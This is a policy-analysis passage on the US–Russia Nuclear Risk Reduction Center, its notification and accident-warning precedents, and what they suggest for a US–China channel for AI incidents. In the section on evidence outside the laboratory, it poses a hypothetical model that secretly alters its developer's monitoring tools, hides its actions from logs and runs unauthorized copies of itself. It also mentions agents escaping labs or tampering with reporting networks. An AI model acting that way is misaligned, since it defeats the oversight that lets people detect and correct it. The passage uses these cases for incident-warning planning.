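The New START notifications continued. In 2022 Russia sent 891, up from 677 the year before, and the United States sent 1,182, up from 1,027. The increase was probably in part a recovery from the pandemic, but the two governments were still exchanging five or six messages a day about their nuclear forces while on opposite sides of a major war. Gottemoeller and Zhukov believe that this helped each side avoid misreading the other's movements. That is plausible, although they do not identify a misunderstanding that a notification prevented.

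In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START and said it would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine's defense. Russia then stopped sending regular updates on its nuclear forces. The United States kept sending its own for several months, hoping to persuade Russia to come back, but Russia did not. TASS's *Russia, US to retain notifications on ICBM, SLBM launches under 1988 treaty* (2023) reported that on June 1 the United States stopped too and withdrew the visas of Russian inspectors.

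Two days later Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, confirmed that New START notifications would not resume. But he said the procedures under the 1988 launch agreement "will be maintained from our side", China Daily reported.

Officials told Hammer that Russia would probably send less than 10 percent as many notifications as it had in 2019, which works out to fewer than two a week. William Alberque, then at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, warned that the loss of information would raise the risk of conflict and might encourage an arms race. Staff at both ends still tested the line and exchanged messages about maintenance.

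In September 2025, Russia offered to keep observing New START's numerical limits for one year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea, but the United States apparently never formally answered. The treaty ended on February 5, 2026. That day Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of an extension, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). A week later, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did.

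The expiry changed little for the center, since the treaty's notifications had ended more than two and a half years earlier. Accepting the Russian offer would probably not have restored them, because the offer covered only the treaty's limits.

### Why the launch notices survived

The launch agreement began as part of a larger treaty. Reagan proposed advance notice of missile launches in 1982, during the negotiations that eventually produced START, and both sides wrote similar procedures into the draft. START was taking a long time, so in May 1988 the United States suggested a separate agreement on launch notices alone, and Shultz and Shevardnadze signed it in Moscow on May 31, according to Russian Life (2009). START was not ready for signature until 1991.

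Because of that decision, the duty to announce launches under the 1988 agreement continued after START expired in 2009 and New START expired in 2026. It also meant that Russia could keep the 1988 agreement when it suspended New START without appearing to back down.

The launch notice also reveals little, because American and Russian satellites are built to spot the bright, hot launch of a long-range missile within minutes. The notice mainly keeps the other side from drawing the wrong conclusion about a launch it would soon detect anyway. New START notifications covered the status and location of individual weapons, which the other side could not always see. A government in a dispute has more reason to withhold that kind of information.

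An episode in November 2024 fits this explanation. Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile's shorter range put it outside the 1988 agreement, so Russia had no duty to announce the launch, as Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov pointed out. But he also said that Russia's risk reduction center had sent the United States an automatic warning 30 minutes beforehand, according to TASS's *Kremlin clarifies notification process for Oreshnik missile launch*. Pentagon spokeswoman Sabrina Singh confirmed that the United States had received short notice "through nuclear risk reduction channels", according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia pre-notified US of 'Oreshnik' missile strike before attack on Dnipro*.

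It is unclear how automatic the warning was. If a system sent it without anyone's approval, Russia had extended its routine beyond what the agreement requires. If an official approved it, it was an ad hoc message, perhaps sent partly to draw attention to the new weapon. In either case, Russia had good reason to ensure that American officers did not mistake the missile for something worse. The warning reduced the chance that the attack would lead to a wider war, but it did not protect the people of Dnipro.

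The Oreshnik warning resembles an AI warning more closely than an ordinary launch notice does. It arrived minutes before the event, it concerned something that could do real damage, and no agreement required it. However, Russia knew exactly what was about to happen, whereas the operators of a runaway AI system would not.

Moscow remains committed to the arrangement for ordinary launches. According to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026), the Russian Foreign Ministry criticized the 41 governments' appeal as legally unsound in August 2026, but said that Russia already gives the United States such notices on a reciprocal basis. The ministry interpreted the appeal as aimed at countries without such an arrangement. In November the Congressional Research Service also noted Russia's stated commitment to the notices.

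### What the center still handles

Most of the center's work no longer concerns Russian nuclear weapons. The center was still doing its conventional, chemical and cyber work in December 2024 (Gamberini, 2024, *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NNRRC)*).

Another large source of messages, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, had already shrunk or disappeared. It accounted for 899 messages in 2022, but Russia withdrew in November 2023 and the United States suspended its participation a month later. At the 2022 rate, the center would handle about 2,000 notifications a year from the remaining agreements, plus the launch notices. Most of the 2,000 would come from the Vienna Document, and most of the rest from the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Hague Code, which has 145 member countries.

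That is well under half of the 2022 total, but enough to keep the watch officers in practice. The American end of the Moscow link stays open around the clock partly because the same staff serve dozens of other countries, which spreads the cost. A new office that handled only AI warnings from China would need the same three shifts and might wait months for its first real message.

### Keeping an AI link in daily use

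A US–China link for AI incidents would face that problem from the start. Serious incidents would probably be rare, and both governments might hesitate to report them. Regular line tests would be the easiest remedy, since they require no agreement about AI and reveal nothing. Washington and Moscow have continued theirs through the worst period in their relations since the Cold War. An AI link may not need a test every two hours, but a person should answer each test.

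Tests keep the operators in practice but don't prepare the specialists who would have to interpret a warning or the officials who would have to act on it. Those people need exercises with invented incidents, perhaps every few months, in which a message goes from the drafting agency in one country to the technical experts in the other. The two sides could use the results to correct the format. They could also time each step, as Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest for the nuclear centers.

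The link would also benefit from carrying real messages. The closest AI counterpart to a launch notice would be advance notice of a planned event that the other side might detect and misread, such as a large security exercise in which AI agents attack a government's own networks and some of their traffic might cross borders. Military planners would object to announcing many of these exercises, but civilian agencies could start with their own. The governments could also send each other new safety rules and incident reports that they had already published. Officials could find these documents online, but sending them would keep the translators and technical contacts working together.

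For actual incidents, the two governments could approve a short first message in advance. It might contain only the time of discovery, whether the event was still under way, which networks it had reached, and whom to call. An officer could send it without waiting for a minister's approval. A fuller account would come later and need approval, because it could expose commercial or military secrets. Deciding who may declare that an incident has begun is the hard part. A missile test is scheduled in advance, but a developer's staff may spend hours arguing over whether an AI system is out of control or merely malfunctioning.

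The experience with New START suggests that the link should be legally separate from any larger bargain. If Washington and Beijing made incident warnings part of a deal on computer chips or trade, a dispute over the deal could end the warnings. A short agreement covering only the link and its messages would be easier to keep. Even then, some messages would be more likely to continue than others. A government whose runaway system is already attacking the other side's networks has a strong reason to explain what is happening, because the victim will notice the attack anyway. Reports of a stolen model or a near miss inside a laboratory are more like the New START data, and would probably be the first to stop in a quarrel.

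## Warnings about accidents: Chernobyl, a Norwegian rocket and September 2001

Most of the center's notifications concern planned events or forces a government already controls, but an AI accident would probably surprise the government of the country where it happened. The closest precedents are the few occasions when one state had to tell another about an emergency. The NRRC carried the message in only one of the cases below.

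### The 1971 duty to report accidents

The United States and the Soviet Union promised to warn each other of nuclear accidents sixteen years before they agreed to set up the centers. During their first talks on limiting strategic weapons, the two delegations found that they both worried about accidental war. A working group drafted an agreement on what the two governments should tell each other after a nuclear incident, and they signed it on September 30, 1971. The agreement has no end date.

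The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) requires each side to immediately report to the other any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The weapon's owner must also try to make it harmless or destroy it. Each side must also report unidentified objects detected by missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if either could lead to war. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, either side may inform the other or ask for information.

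The word "unexplained" lets a government report an event before it knows the cause. Under an AI agreement with similar wording, a government could send a warning before the developer had determined whether its system had escaped control or merely malfunctioned.

The agreement directs urgent messages to the hotline, which may be why the 1987 negotiators left accident reports off the centers' list. In September 1976 the two governments added a protocol to speed up these messages. The sender would transmit the code word ATOM and a three-digit number, and the recipient would look up the full text, which it already had. The protocol appears to have stayed secret until the Carter presidential library released it in 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

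| Code | Event | Recipient's duty to send information |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | Accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident with a possible nuclear detonation | As it sees fit |
| 222 | Warning systems detect unidentified objects | Urgent |
| 333 | Interference with warning systems or their communications | Urgent |
| 444 | Failed launch of a missile without a nuclear weapon, which may fly beyond national territory | As it sees fit |
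| 555 | Unexplained nuclear incident, and the sender wants an explanation | Urgent |
| 666 | Unexplained nuclear incident, and the sender fears the other side will misread its actions | As it sees fit |

Three of the six messages are questions, which the recipient must answer urgently with whatever it knows. The good-will clause that governs the center's ad hoc messages imposes no such duty, but an AI agreement could benefit from one. If an unknown agent were attacking a country's power grid, the government might want to ask a rival whether the agent was theirs before it had anything to report.

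The codes saved time on typing and translation, which were already fairly quick. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977) estimated that a message of two or three sentences could reach Moscow within five minutes of the president's approval. Translating an incoming message had typically taken about ten minutes. The codes did not speed up the approval itself, and a president woken at night by news of an accident with a nuclear weapon would probably have asked questions before giving it.

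There is no clear public case of either government acting on the accident duty. That is weak evidence that neither did, because the protocol was secret and presidents had rarely disclosed their hotline messages. The Pentagon paper mentions only the exchanges during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war as public, and adds that Washington and Moscow had used the line infrequently since then.

### A false alarm in 1979

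One event came close to what the agreement describes. On November 9, 1979, a test tape simulating a missile attack on the United States sent false data from NORAD, the command that watches for such attacks, to other American commands. They all recognized the data as false in under six minutes, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission*.

Washington seems not to have told Moscow about the false alert. It could have argued that it had nothing to report because six minutes of bad data never created a risk of war. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, learned of the alert from "reports" and several days later sent President Jimmy Carter a message through the Soviet ambassador. Brezhnev called the false alert "fraught with a tremendous danger" and added that "there should be no errors in such matters," according to the National Security Archive's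 *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*.

In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, the White House military aide William Odom dismissed Brezhnev's message as the opening of a propaganda campaign. The United States was about to ask its allies to approve new nuclear missiles in Europe, and officials feared that Moscow would use the false alert to turn people against the missiles. The approved draft of the American reply called the message "inaccurate and unacceptable." Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, thought this language was gratuitously insulting. He also wrote that false alerts of this kind were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

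Both sides had some reason to be suspicious. Brezhnev had learned secondhand of an alert in American nuclear forces, and the Americans had good grounds to expect that he would exploit it. A short notice that day might have reassured him, but it would also have given him written confirmation of an embarrassing error. A government that admitted losing control of an AI system would take the same risk, perhaps while its companies were trying to sell similar systems abroad.

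Shulman's remark raises a different problem. If false alerts were common, a duty to report every one would have forced governments to send embarrassing messages regularly, and officials might soon have found reasons not to. The 1971 text avoids this by requiring reports only when there is a risk of war, but each government decides whether its own mistake was that serious.

### Chernobyl and the 1986 convention

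A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on April 26, 1986. The Soviet government made no public statement until the evening of April 28, after instruments at a nuclear plant in Sweden had detected the fallout. By then radioactive material had been spreading across Europe for more than two days, and governments had lost time they could have used to check food and advise people to stay indoors.

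President Reagan ordered a task force on April 29, led by the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, to coordinate the American response. *Statement by Principal Deputy Press Secretary Speakes* (Speakes, 1986) lists members from that agency, the Energy Department, the Air Force, and the weather and aviation agencies. A warning from Moscow would have needed to reach most of these people, few of whom would normally have handled messages about Soviet weapons.

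In mid-May Gorbachev suggested international measures on reactor safety, and Speakes said the United States strongly supported "prompt reporting on accidents." On May 21 the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear safety and inspections, decided to have government experts draft two agreements, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). One covered assistance after an accident and the other warnings. The IAEA's members adopted the warning agreement on September 26, and it took effect a month later.

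Under the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a government must send a warning if an accident has released radioactive material or is likely to, and if the release has crossed a border, or could cross one, in a way that could matter for another state's safety. The government therefore has to send the warning before any harm abroad is certain. The convention covers reactors "wherever located," fuel and waste facilities, transport, and radioactive materials used in medicine, industry and spacecraft.

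It also covers accidents involving "persons or legal entities" under a state's jurisdiction. If a private company runs the reactor, the government must still warn other countries. An AI agreement would need the same rule, because private companies develop most of the strongest models.

The government must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the countries that the accident has affected or may affect. The first message gives the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The government can send it directly or through the IAEA, which then informs its members and the convention's other parties. Each country must name a contact point that is always available.

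A fuller report follows "promptly," with whatever the government knows about eight subjects. The right-hand column suggests what a comparable AI report might contain.

| Required by the convention | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Time, location and nature of the accident | Time of discovery, systems affected, and whether operators can stop the system |
| Facility or activity involved | Developer, model and the task it was performing |
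| Cause and likely development | Suspected cause, and whether the system is copying itself |
| Amount, composition and height of the release | Known copies, their abilities, and the accounts or passwords they hold |
| Weather and water conditions | Networks and computing services the system could reach next |
| Results of environmental monitoring | Server addresses, file names and other traces to search for |
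| Protective measures outside the site | Accounts suspended and servers disconnected |
| Predicted behavior of the release over time | Likely response to an attempt to shut the system down |

The weather row shows how much easier the nuclear report is to use than the AI one. A Norwegian meteorologist who knows a radioactive plume's height and the wind forecast can work out where the plume will go without trusting Moscow's estimate. Nobody can yet forecast the path of a runaway AI system in the same way, and an adversarial one might change its behavior once people start looking for it.

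Under the convention, recipients may use the fuller report without restriction unless the sender provided it in confidence. The 1987 agreement on the centers has the opposite default. The convention's rule would suit AI warnings better when a recipient has to pass an address to a computing company within the hour.

The convention's list of covered facilities and activities does not include nuclear weapons, so states don't have to report an accident with a warhead. They may choose to report accidents that they aren't required to. The convention also allowed members to reject binding settlement of disputes by arbitration or the International Court of Justice, and the United States, the Soviet Union, China and France all did so. A country that hid an accident would anger its neighbors but probably wouldn't have to answer for it in court.

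Even with those exemptions, the convention is a better precedent for China than anything in the NRRC's history with Moscow. China signed on the first day and declared that it would apply the terms provisionally until they became binding on it. It thereby accepted a duty to report an accident immediately to any country put in danger, even if the accident happened at a civilian company. But it did so alongside dozens of other states and after another country's disaster. A two-way promise to the United States about Chinese AI laboratories would be more sensitive.

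### Two submarines

Within days of signing, the Soviet Union had to decide whether to report an accident. On October 3, 1986, leaking missile fuel caused an explosion aboard K-219, a submarine with about 30 nuclear warheads, northeast of Bermuda. The crew put out the fire but had to shut down the reactors by hand. The sailor Sergey Preminin died in the reactor compartment, and the submarine sank three days later while a Soviet merchant ship was trying to tow it.

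This time Moscow told Washington quickly. Gorbachev's message arrived two hours before the Soviet news agency TASS reported the fire, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1986). In it, Gorbachev assured Reagan that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion, an accidental missile launch or radioactive contamination. The National Security Archive (2016) dates the message to October 3, while Reagan (1986), in *Diary Entry*, recorded it on the 4th and wrote, "Seems Chernobyl had an effect." Reagan offered help, and the White House praised Moscow for the quick notice.

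These were the dangers the 1971 agreement was meant to address, but neither government seems to have invoked it. Moscow had ruled out a nuclear explosion, so it could have argued that the duty to warn did not apply. The new convention was not yet in force, although the Soviet Union had promised to apply it provisionally. It seems to cover a submarine's reactors but not its warheads, and only if radioactive material might reach another country. On Moscow's account, then, the warning may have been voluntary under both agreements.

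Gorbachev had other reasons to send the message. He was due to meet Reagan in Iceland the following week, and the secrecy over Chernobyl had damaged the Soviet Union's reputation. In addition, the submarine was on fire in the Atlantic, 500 to 600 miles from Bermuda, where the US Navy was almost certain to notice it.

According to Politburo minutes published by the National Security Archive, some Soviet leaders worried that the Americans would raise parts of the wreck and study the design. The head of the navy replied that it was too outdated to interest them. Disclosure therefore did the Soviet military little harm. A runaway AI model would often be its developer's newest and most valuable system, so rivals would be more interested in studying it.

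A second submarine, the Komsomolets, caught fire and sank in the Norwegian Sea in April 1989, when the convention was in force. Moscow contacted the IAEA early the next day. Gorbachev also sent brief messages to the leaders of Norway, Britain and the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Sub Radiation Peril, Soviets Say*. Naval experts had reportedly assured him that the crew had shut down the reactors when the fire broke out, and Moscow told the IAEA there was no danger of contamination.

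It is unclear whether Moscow treated the message to the IAEA as a duty or a courtesy. The country closest to the wreck and the IAEA both heard within about a day, much better than in 1986. The convention probably helped by making it obvious whom to tell. Neither submarine accident was a hard test of Moscow's honesty, because other countries were likely to find out and the official news was reassuring.

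### The Norwegian rocket

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket to study the northern lights. Russian officers at the Olenegorsk radar station saw what looked like a four-stage missile rising off Norway's northern coast. Its altitude and range resembled those of the Trident II, an American submarine-launched nuclear missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert, and he and his military leaders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to authorize a nuclear strike, as Gottemoeller and Zhukov recount.

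On December 21, five weeks before the launch, the scientists had asked the Norwegian Foreign Ministry to inform neighboring countries, according to the Nuclear Museum. Norway's notice gave a launch window of January 15 to February 10. It reached Russia's Foreign Ministry, but the radar crew knew nothing about it.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it "fair to assume" that the warning would have reached the right people if Norway and Russia had arranged to route it through the Russian risk reduction center. But the center is part of the Defense Ministry, which may already have known. Yury Fokin, a Russian Foreign Ministry official, said his ministry had passed on the announcement twice, on December 28 and December 30, according to The Moscow Times' *Ministry Warned, Twice*.

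Fokin was defending his own ministry and had an obvious reason to blame another one. Nobody has publicly established where the notice stopped. But if he was right, getting it to the Defense Ministry was not enough, because it did not get from the office that received it to the crew watching the screen.

A center would have made the notice more likely to reach the right military units. Its officers handle launch notices regularly and should know which units need them, while an ordinary ministry office might file a letter about the northern lights with the scientific mail. A format like the one for missile launches, with its four-day window, would also have helped. Norway's notice covered almost four weeks, too long for a radar crew to stay on the lookout for a research rocket.

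The crew might still have been alarmed. Norwegian scientists had launched 607 research rockets since 1962 without causing a crisis, but this one was much bigger. An officer who had read the notice might have expected another small rocket and not connected the notice with something the size of a Trident. A faster notice would not have solved that problem if the form had no space for the rocket's size or number of stages.

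The claim about the Russian center is plausible but overstated. Routing the notice through the center would probably have reduced the chance of an alert. To nearly rule one out, the notice would also have had to give a narrower launch window, warn that this rocket would look unusual on radar, and reach the crew on duty.

In an AI incident, the people defending the recipient's networks would be in the radar crew's position. They may work for a military command, a civilian cyber agency or an electricity company, and they may never have heard of the office that received the warning. If an American AI agent breaks into their systems, they need to know what its activity looks like in their logs. A warning that "an AI system is behaving unexpectedly" would be too vague to help them much, as a four-week launch window is for a radar crew.

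### September 11, 2001

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States raised the alert level of its armed forces. Russian officers could have noticed the change and wondered whether it was aimed at them. The military would normally have used its own link to Moscow, but the Pentagon's link was down, so Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, sent an ad hoc message through the NRRC. The message concerned an emergency, but it did not warn of an imminent danger to Russia.

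The September 2001 message was two sentences long. In it, the United States told Moscow that it had moved to DEFCON 3 and added, "This is not directed at Russia, this is due to current emergency situations," according to Gottemoeller and Zhukov. The U.S. State Department's 2012 fact sheet describes the alert as the military's highest level, but DEFCON 3 is the middle of a five-step scale, and the wording of the message is better evidence of the alert level.

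Putin was the first foreign leader to call President George W. Bush and offer help. His call does not show that the message prevented a misunderstanding, because Putin had plenty of other information. The attacks were on television around the world, so Russian officials could easily believe the explanation. They would have had more trouble believing it if American forces had gone on alert for no visible reason.

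Armitage's message was also easy to write because he only had to explain what his own government was doing, which he knew, and not who had carried out the attacks or whether more were coming. Washington and Beijing could copy this part of the center's work without agreeing on what counts as a loss of control. If the United States disconnected military networks or put its cyber forces on alert because of a runaway model, it could tell China that these steps were defensive and had nothing to do with China. Code 666 in the 1976 protocol served much the same purpose.

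The episode also supports having a second line. The center was useful that day partly because its equipment and staff were separate from the Pentagon's. An AI system that was breaking into government networks might disable or tamper with the network meant for reporting the intrusion. A backup on different equipment, which both sides tested as often as the main line, would cost little compared with the damage from losing contact.

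### Evidence outside the laboratory

Sweden could tell without Moscow's help that something had gone wrong in April 1986, because radioactive fallout sets off instruments and its composition helps specialists tell a reactor accident from a bomb test. In the other cases, outsiders could observe a burning submarine, a track on a radar screen or live television pictures. A warning explained evidence that the recipient already had or could expect to find.

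A loss of control at an AI company might produce no such evidence. Suppose a model used to write software secretly alters the company's monitoring tools so that its actions no longer appear in the logs. It then spends a week running unauthorized copies of itself on the company's computers. Nothing has crossed a border, and an outside observer would see only a data center drawing electricity as usual. Even if a copy later moved to a rented server abroad, the transfer might look like that of any other large, encrypted file.

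This makes silence more tempting. In October 1986 Gorbachev had to expect the Americans to learn about K-219 anyway, so telling them first earned goodwill and gave away very little. A government that learned of a hidden AI incident could reasonably hope that the developer would fix it before anyone else noticed. Domestic reporting rules would help the government find out, but they would not give it Gorbachev's reason to tell a rival.

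It also makes the convention's trigger hard to apply. Physicists can estimate whether a radioactive release will cross a border and which countries it will reach, but an AI developer may not know whether a copy of its model has left the developer's computers. If an agreement required a report only when another country was in danger, the developer could honestly say it had no evidence of that, particularly if the system had tampered with the logs. A better trigger might be the loss of reliable monitoring of a system that can reach outside networks, because the developer could establish that from its own records or the gaps in them.

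When evidence does cross a border, it may mislead. Foreign engineers who find an intruder in an electricity network can record its commands and trace some of the servers it used, perhaps to an American data center. But this will not necessarily show whether a person gave the orders. The Russian radar crew had a similar problem in 1995. Their equipment measured the rocket accurately, but they still drew a frightening conclusion.

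The sender could list the addresses the agent had used, the accounts it had taken over and the files it tended to leave behind, so that the recipient could check the warning. If Chinese engineers found those traces where the Americans had told them to look, Beijing would have some evidence that the warning was true, though not that the attack was accidental. The engineers could also start removing the agent while their leaders argued about motives.

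The convention requires updates until the emergency ends. After a nuclear accident, monitoring stations can confirm that a release has stopped and radiation levels are falling. A developer that had shut down every known copy of a model could not be sure that no other copy existed, so its government would have difficulty knowing when to send the last message. It could tell the other side how long the search had lasted, which systems it had covered and when investigators last found a sign of activity, but the recipient would have to decide for itself when to stop looking.

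## Cyber incident messages since 2013

The center's work on cyberattacks is its closest precedent for handling AI incidents. Private companies own most of the computers involved, and investigators often can't tell at first who caused an incident or why. In June 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the center's link to ask each other about such incidents. Neither did so until October 2016, and they have sent few cyber messages since.

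### Three lines, from technicians to the White House

Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced the agreement on June 17, 2013, during a G8 summit in Northern Ireland. It provided for three lines of communication, according to the White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security*.

| Line | American end | Russian end | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
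| Exchange between computer emergency response teams | US-CERT, in the Department of Homeland Security | Its Russian counterpart | Regular technical information about malicious software that seems to come from the other country |
| The center's existing link | State Department | Defense Ministry | Formal inquiries about serious incidents |
| Secure voice line, as part of the leaders' hotline | White House cybersecurity coordinator | Deputy secretary of the Security Council | Managing a crisis |

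A single incident could involve all three channels. Suppose American engineers found malicious software in a power company's network and traced it to a server in Moscow. US-CERT could send its Russian counterpart the software's identifying details so that Russian technicians could look for it. If the software seemed designed to cause a blackout, the State Department could use the center to ask Moscow what it knew. If a blackout followed, the White House coordinator could call Russia's Security Council.

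This was a new kind of work for the center. A launch notice comes from the government about to launch the missile, while a cyber inquiry would usually come from the victim and go to a government that might have carried out the attack.

In their joint statement, the presidents "authorized" use of the link for urgent messages that could prevent a misunderstanding. They did not set a deadline for replies or list incidents that either side had to report. The good-will clause of the 1987 agreement already allowed messages on any subject, so the main change was that staff at each center now knew a cyber inquiry might arrive.

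The two governments did not fully agree on what a cyber threat was. Americans generally meant break-ins and damage to networks, while Russians also included harmful content spread online. According to *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy* (2024), published by the Moscow research institute PIR Center, they settled on the phrase "threats to or in the use of" information technology, which combined the American "to" with the Russian "in the use of". The United States and China could easily disagree in the same way about whether AI-generated propaganda is an AI incident.

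A joint working group was supposed to put the 2013 measures into practice. It met in Washington that November and discussed how to do so, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission*. The second meeting, planned for Russia in 2014, never took place because the Obama administration froze the commission's work over the conflict in Ukraine. The two sides lost the obvious forum for agreeing on which incidents should prompt a message.

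### The 2016 election messages

During the 2016 presidential campaign, hackers stole and leaked emails from the Democratic National Committee, and intruders scanned state election systems. The Senate Intelligence Committee later counted at least five direct American warnings to Russia. CIA director John Brennan raised the matter with the head of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) in August, and Secretary of State John Kerry spoke to Lavrov. Obama confronted Putin in China on September 5. On October 7 the national security adviser, Susan Rice, gave the Russian ambassador a written message for Putin.

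The fifth warning went over the center's link on October 31, eight days before the election. The committee found that nobody had used the link for a cyber incident before. NBC News noted that the link, which some news reports called the "red phone," carries emails and attachments.

Rice told the committee that Russian officials had often objected that Washington was not using the standard official channels. The message addressed that objection, and she did not regard it as an escalation. The administration believed Obama had already delivered the real warning in September.

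The message referred to American intelligence's public accusation of October 7 and to the scanning of election systems. According to NBC's source, it also said that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applies in cyberspace, and added, "We will hold Russia to those standards."

Officials on both sides thought the message was unclear. A senior American intelligence official called it "muddled" because it drew no clear line and did not spell out consequences, according to an NBC report quoted in emptywheel's *One Day after Senior Intelligence Official Leaks Details of Red Phone Call* (2016). Oleg Khramov, deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, called it "vaguely-worded" and said it repeated media reports, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Reveals U.S. Appeals for Help in Election Hacking Investigation* (2017). Unlike Khramov, the American official had no interest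 in belittling the message. The sender had a template for crisis messages, according to a Washington Post column cited in VOA's *Kremlin*, but a template is of little help when officials have not decided whether they are asking a question or making a threat.

The committee knew of eight messages in the exchange, four from each side, and found that only three had any substance. One was the original warning, and in another the United States sent technical details of the hacking. Khramov dated a request with specific internet addresses to early 2017. If he was right, evidence that Moscow could investigate arrived at least two months after the warning and well after the election.

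The third was presumably the Russian reply. Moscow denied any connection with the activity and said it had also been a victim of some of it. In December 2018, Nikolai Murashov, deputy director of an FSB center for computer incidents, said the center had analyzed the American data and sent an "exhaustive answer" before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, according to The Moscow Times.

Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov gave a different account in December 2019. He said Russia had repeatedly asked for facts between October 2016 and the inauguration and had received "zero response," according to the U.S. State Department transcript *Secretary Michael R. Pompeo and Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov* (2019). His account is hard to reconcile with the committee's findings and with Khramov's description of the second American request.

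Russia offered to publish the whole exchange. Murashov told TASS in 2019 that the State Department had refused, citing the privacy of the channel. The 1987 agreement's confidentiality rule encourages governments to write frankly, but in this case it has also let each side describe the correspondence as it likes.

It is unclear whether the warning had any effect. Rice believed that Russia could have done more before the election and chose not to. This suggested to her that deterrence had worked to some extent, though she could not be sure. Even if she was right, the effect would have come from five warnings and a public accusation together, and the center's message was probably the least important of them.

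The Russian end of the link was also poorly placed for cyber inquiries because it is in the Defense Ministry. In 2018, American prosecutors charged 12 officers of Russian military intelligence, which is part of that ministry, with the hacking. A military recipient is ideal for launch notices, but the inquiry about the hacking went to the ministry that employed the suspects, and the FSB prepared the answer. An AI channel could have the same problem if the office that receives inquiries belongs to a ministry with its own secret AI programs.

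### The SolarWinds notice

The center's other known cyber message went to a friendlier audience, the member states of the OSCE. The OSCE adopted 11 voluntary cyber measures in December 2013 and five more in 2016, according to its *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security*. All 57 member states have made a political commitment to follow the measures, but none of the measures is legally binding. The center's role is to share information about who was behind an attack. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, it first did so to report the SolarWinds breach "in fall 2020."

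SolarWinds is an American company whose software helps organizations manage their networks. Hackers hid malicious code in an update to the software, and customers installed the code with the update. The victims included several US government agencies and cybersecurity companies. EuRepoC (2024), a European database of cyber incidents, lists the breach among the operations of Cozy Bear, a Russian group.

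The fall 2020 date for the SolarWinds notice is doubtful. The breach came to light in December 2020, according to Cyber Escalation Atlas' *SolarWinds (Sunburst)*, and fall ended on December 21, so the notice would have had to go out within days of the discovery. That is possible for a short alert but would have been remarkably fast for a message about who was responsible, since the United States did not formally blame Russia's foreign intelligence service until April 2021. The date comes from an interview with the center's director in May 2023, more than two years later. Most likely, it is slightly off and the notice went out that winter or the following spring.

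The government could not have sent a notice before December, because it learned of the breach only after a private security company, FireEye, discovered it. Private companies would often also be the first to discover that an AI model had been stolen or that an agent had escaped from a laboratory, and the government would learn of it afterward.

Russia is an OSCE member, so it may have received a notice about its own operation. The other members received an official account of an incident they had already been reading about in the news. The notice came too late to be an early warning, but it was somewhat useful to governments deciding whether to join in blaming Russia.

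### About thirty messages

Of the roughly 33,300 messages the center handled between 2017 and 2022, 26 were cyber messages, including both US–Russian and OSCE messages. Between one and all eight of the messages in the 2016 exchange fall outside that period. If there were no others, the center handled about thirty messages in its first nine and a half years of cyber messaging, about as many as the test messages it exchanges with Moscow in two and a half days.

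The record of cyber messages compares even less favorably with that of messages about nuclear testing. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits the size of underground nuclear tests, produced 84 messages between 2017 and 2022, although neither country tested a nuclear weapon in those years. The treaty calls for regular messages whether or not anything happens, while no agreement required messages about cyberattacks, even though they were constant.

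### Working out who did it

Attribution, or finding the source of a cyberattack, usually proceeds in stages. Investigators first collect traces such as internet addresses and fragments of code. These may lead to a server, which the attackers have often rented or hijacked in a third country. Similarities with earlier attacks may then point to a known group. The hardest step is to show that a government gave the group its orders.

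In 2016 American officials wanted the intelligence agencies to agree before accusing anyone, which took time. Avril Haines, then deputy national security adviser, told the Senate committee that the conclusion had to be "absolutely solid" because the administration could not risk having to retract part of it during an election campaign. Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, blamed some delays on differences among the agencies over how to express their confidence. Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson said that as of October 1 the administration had still not decided to name Russia.

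A state may also be unable to share its best evidence. EuRepoC records that Dutch intelligence traced an earlier attack on the State Department by breaking into a server that Cozy Bear used. Showing Moscow that evidence would have revealed to the hackers how the Dutch were watching them.

Russia continues to object that proof is not shared. Artur Lyukmanov, a Russian Foreign Ministry official, complained of American "political attribution" in NAMIB's *Interview by Acting Director of the Department of International Information Security* (2022) and called for governments' agencies to investigate incidents directly. He had a point that an accusation without evidence gives the accused government nothing to check. But if that government was behind the attack, a joint investigation would show it how much the victim knew.

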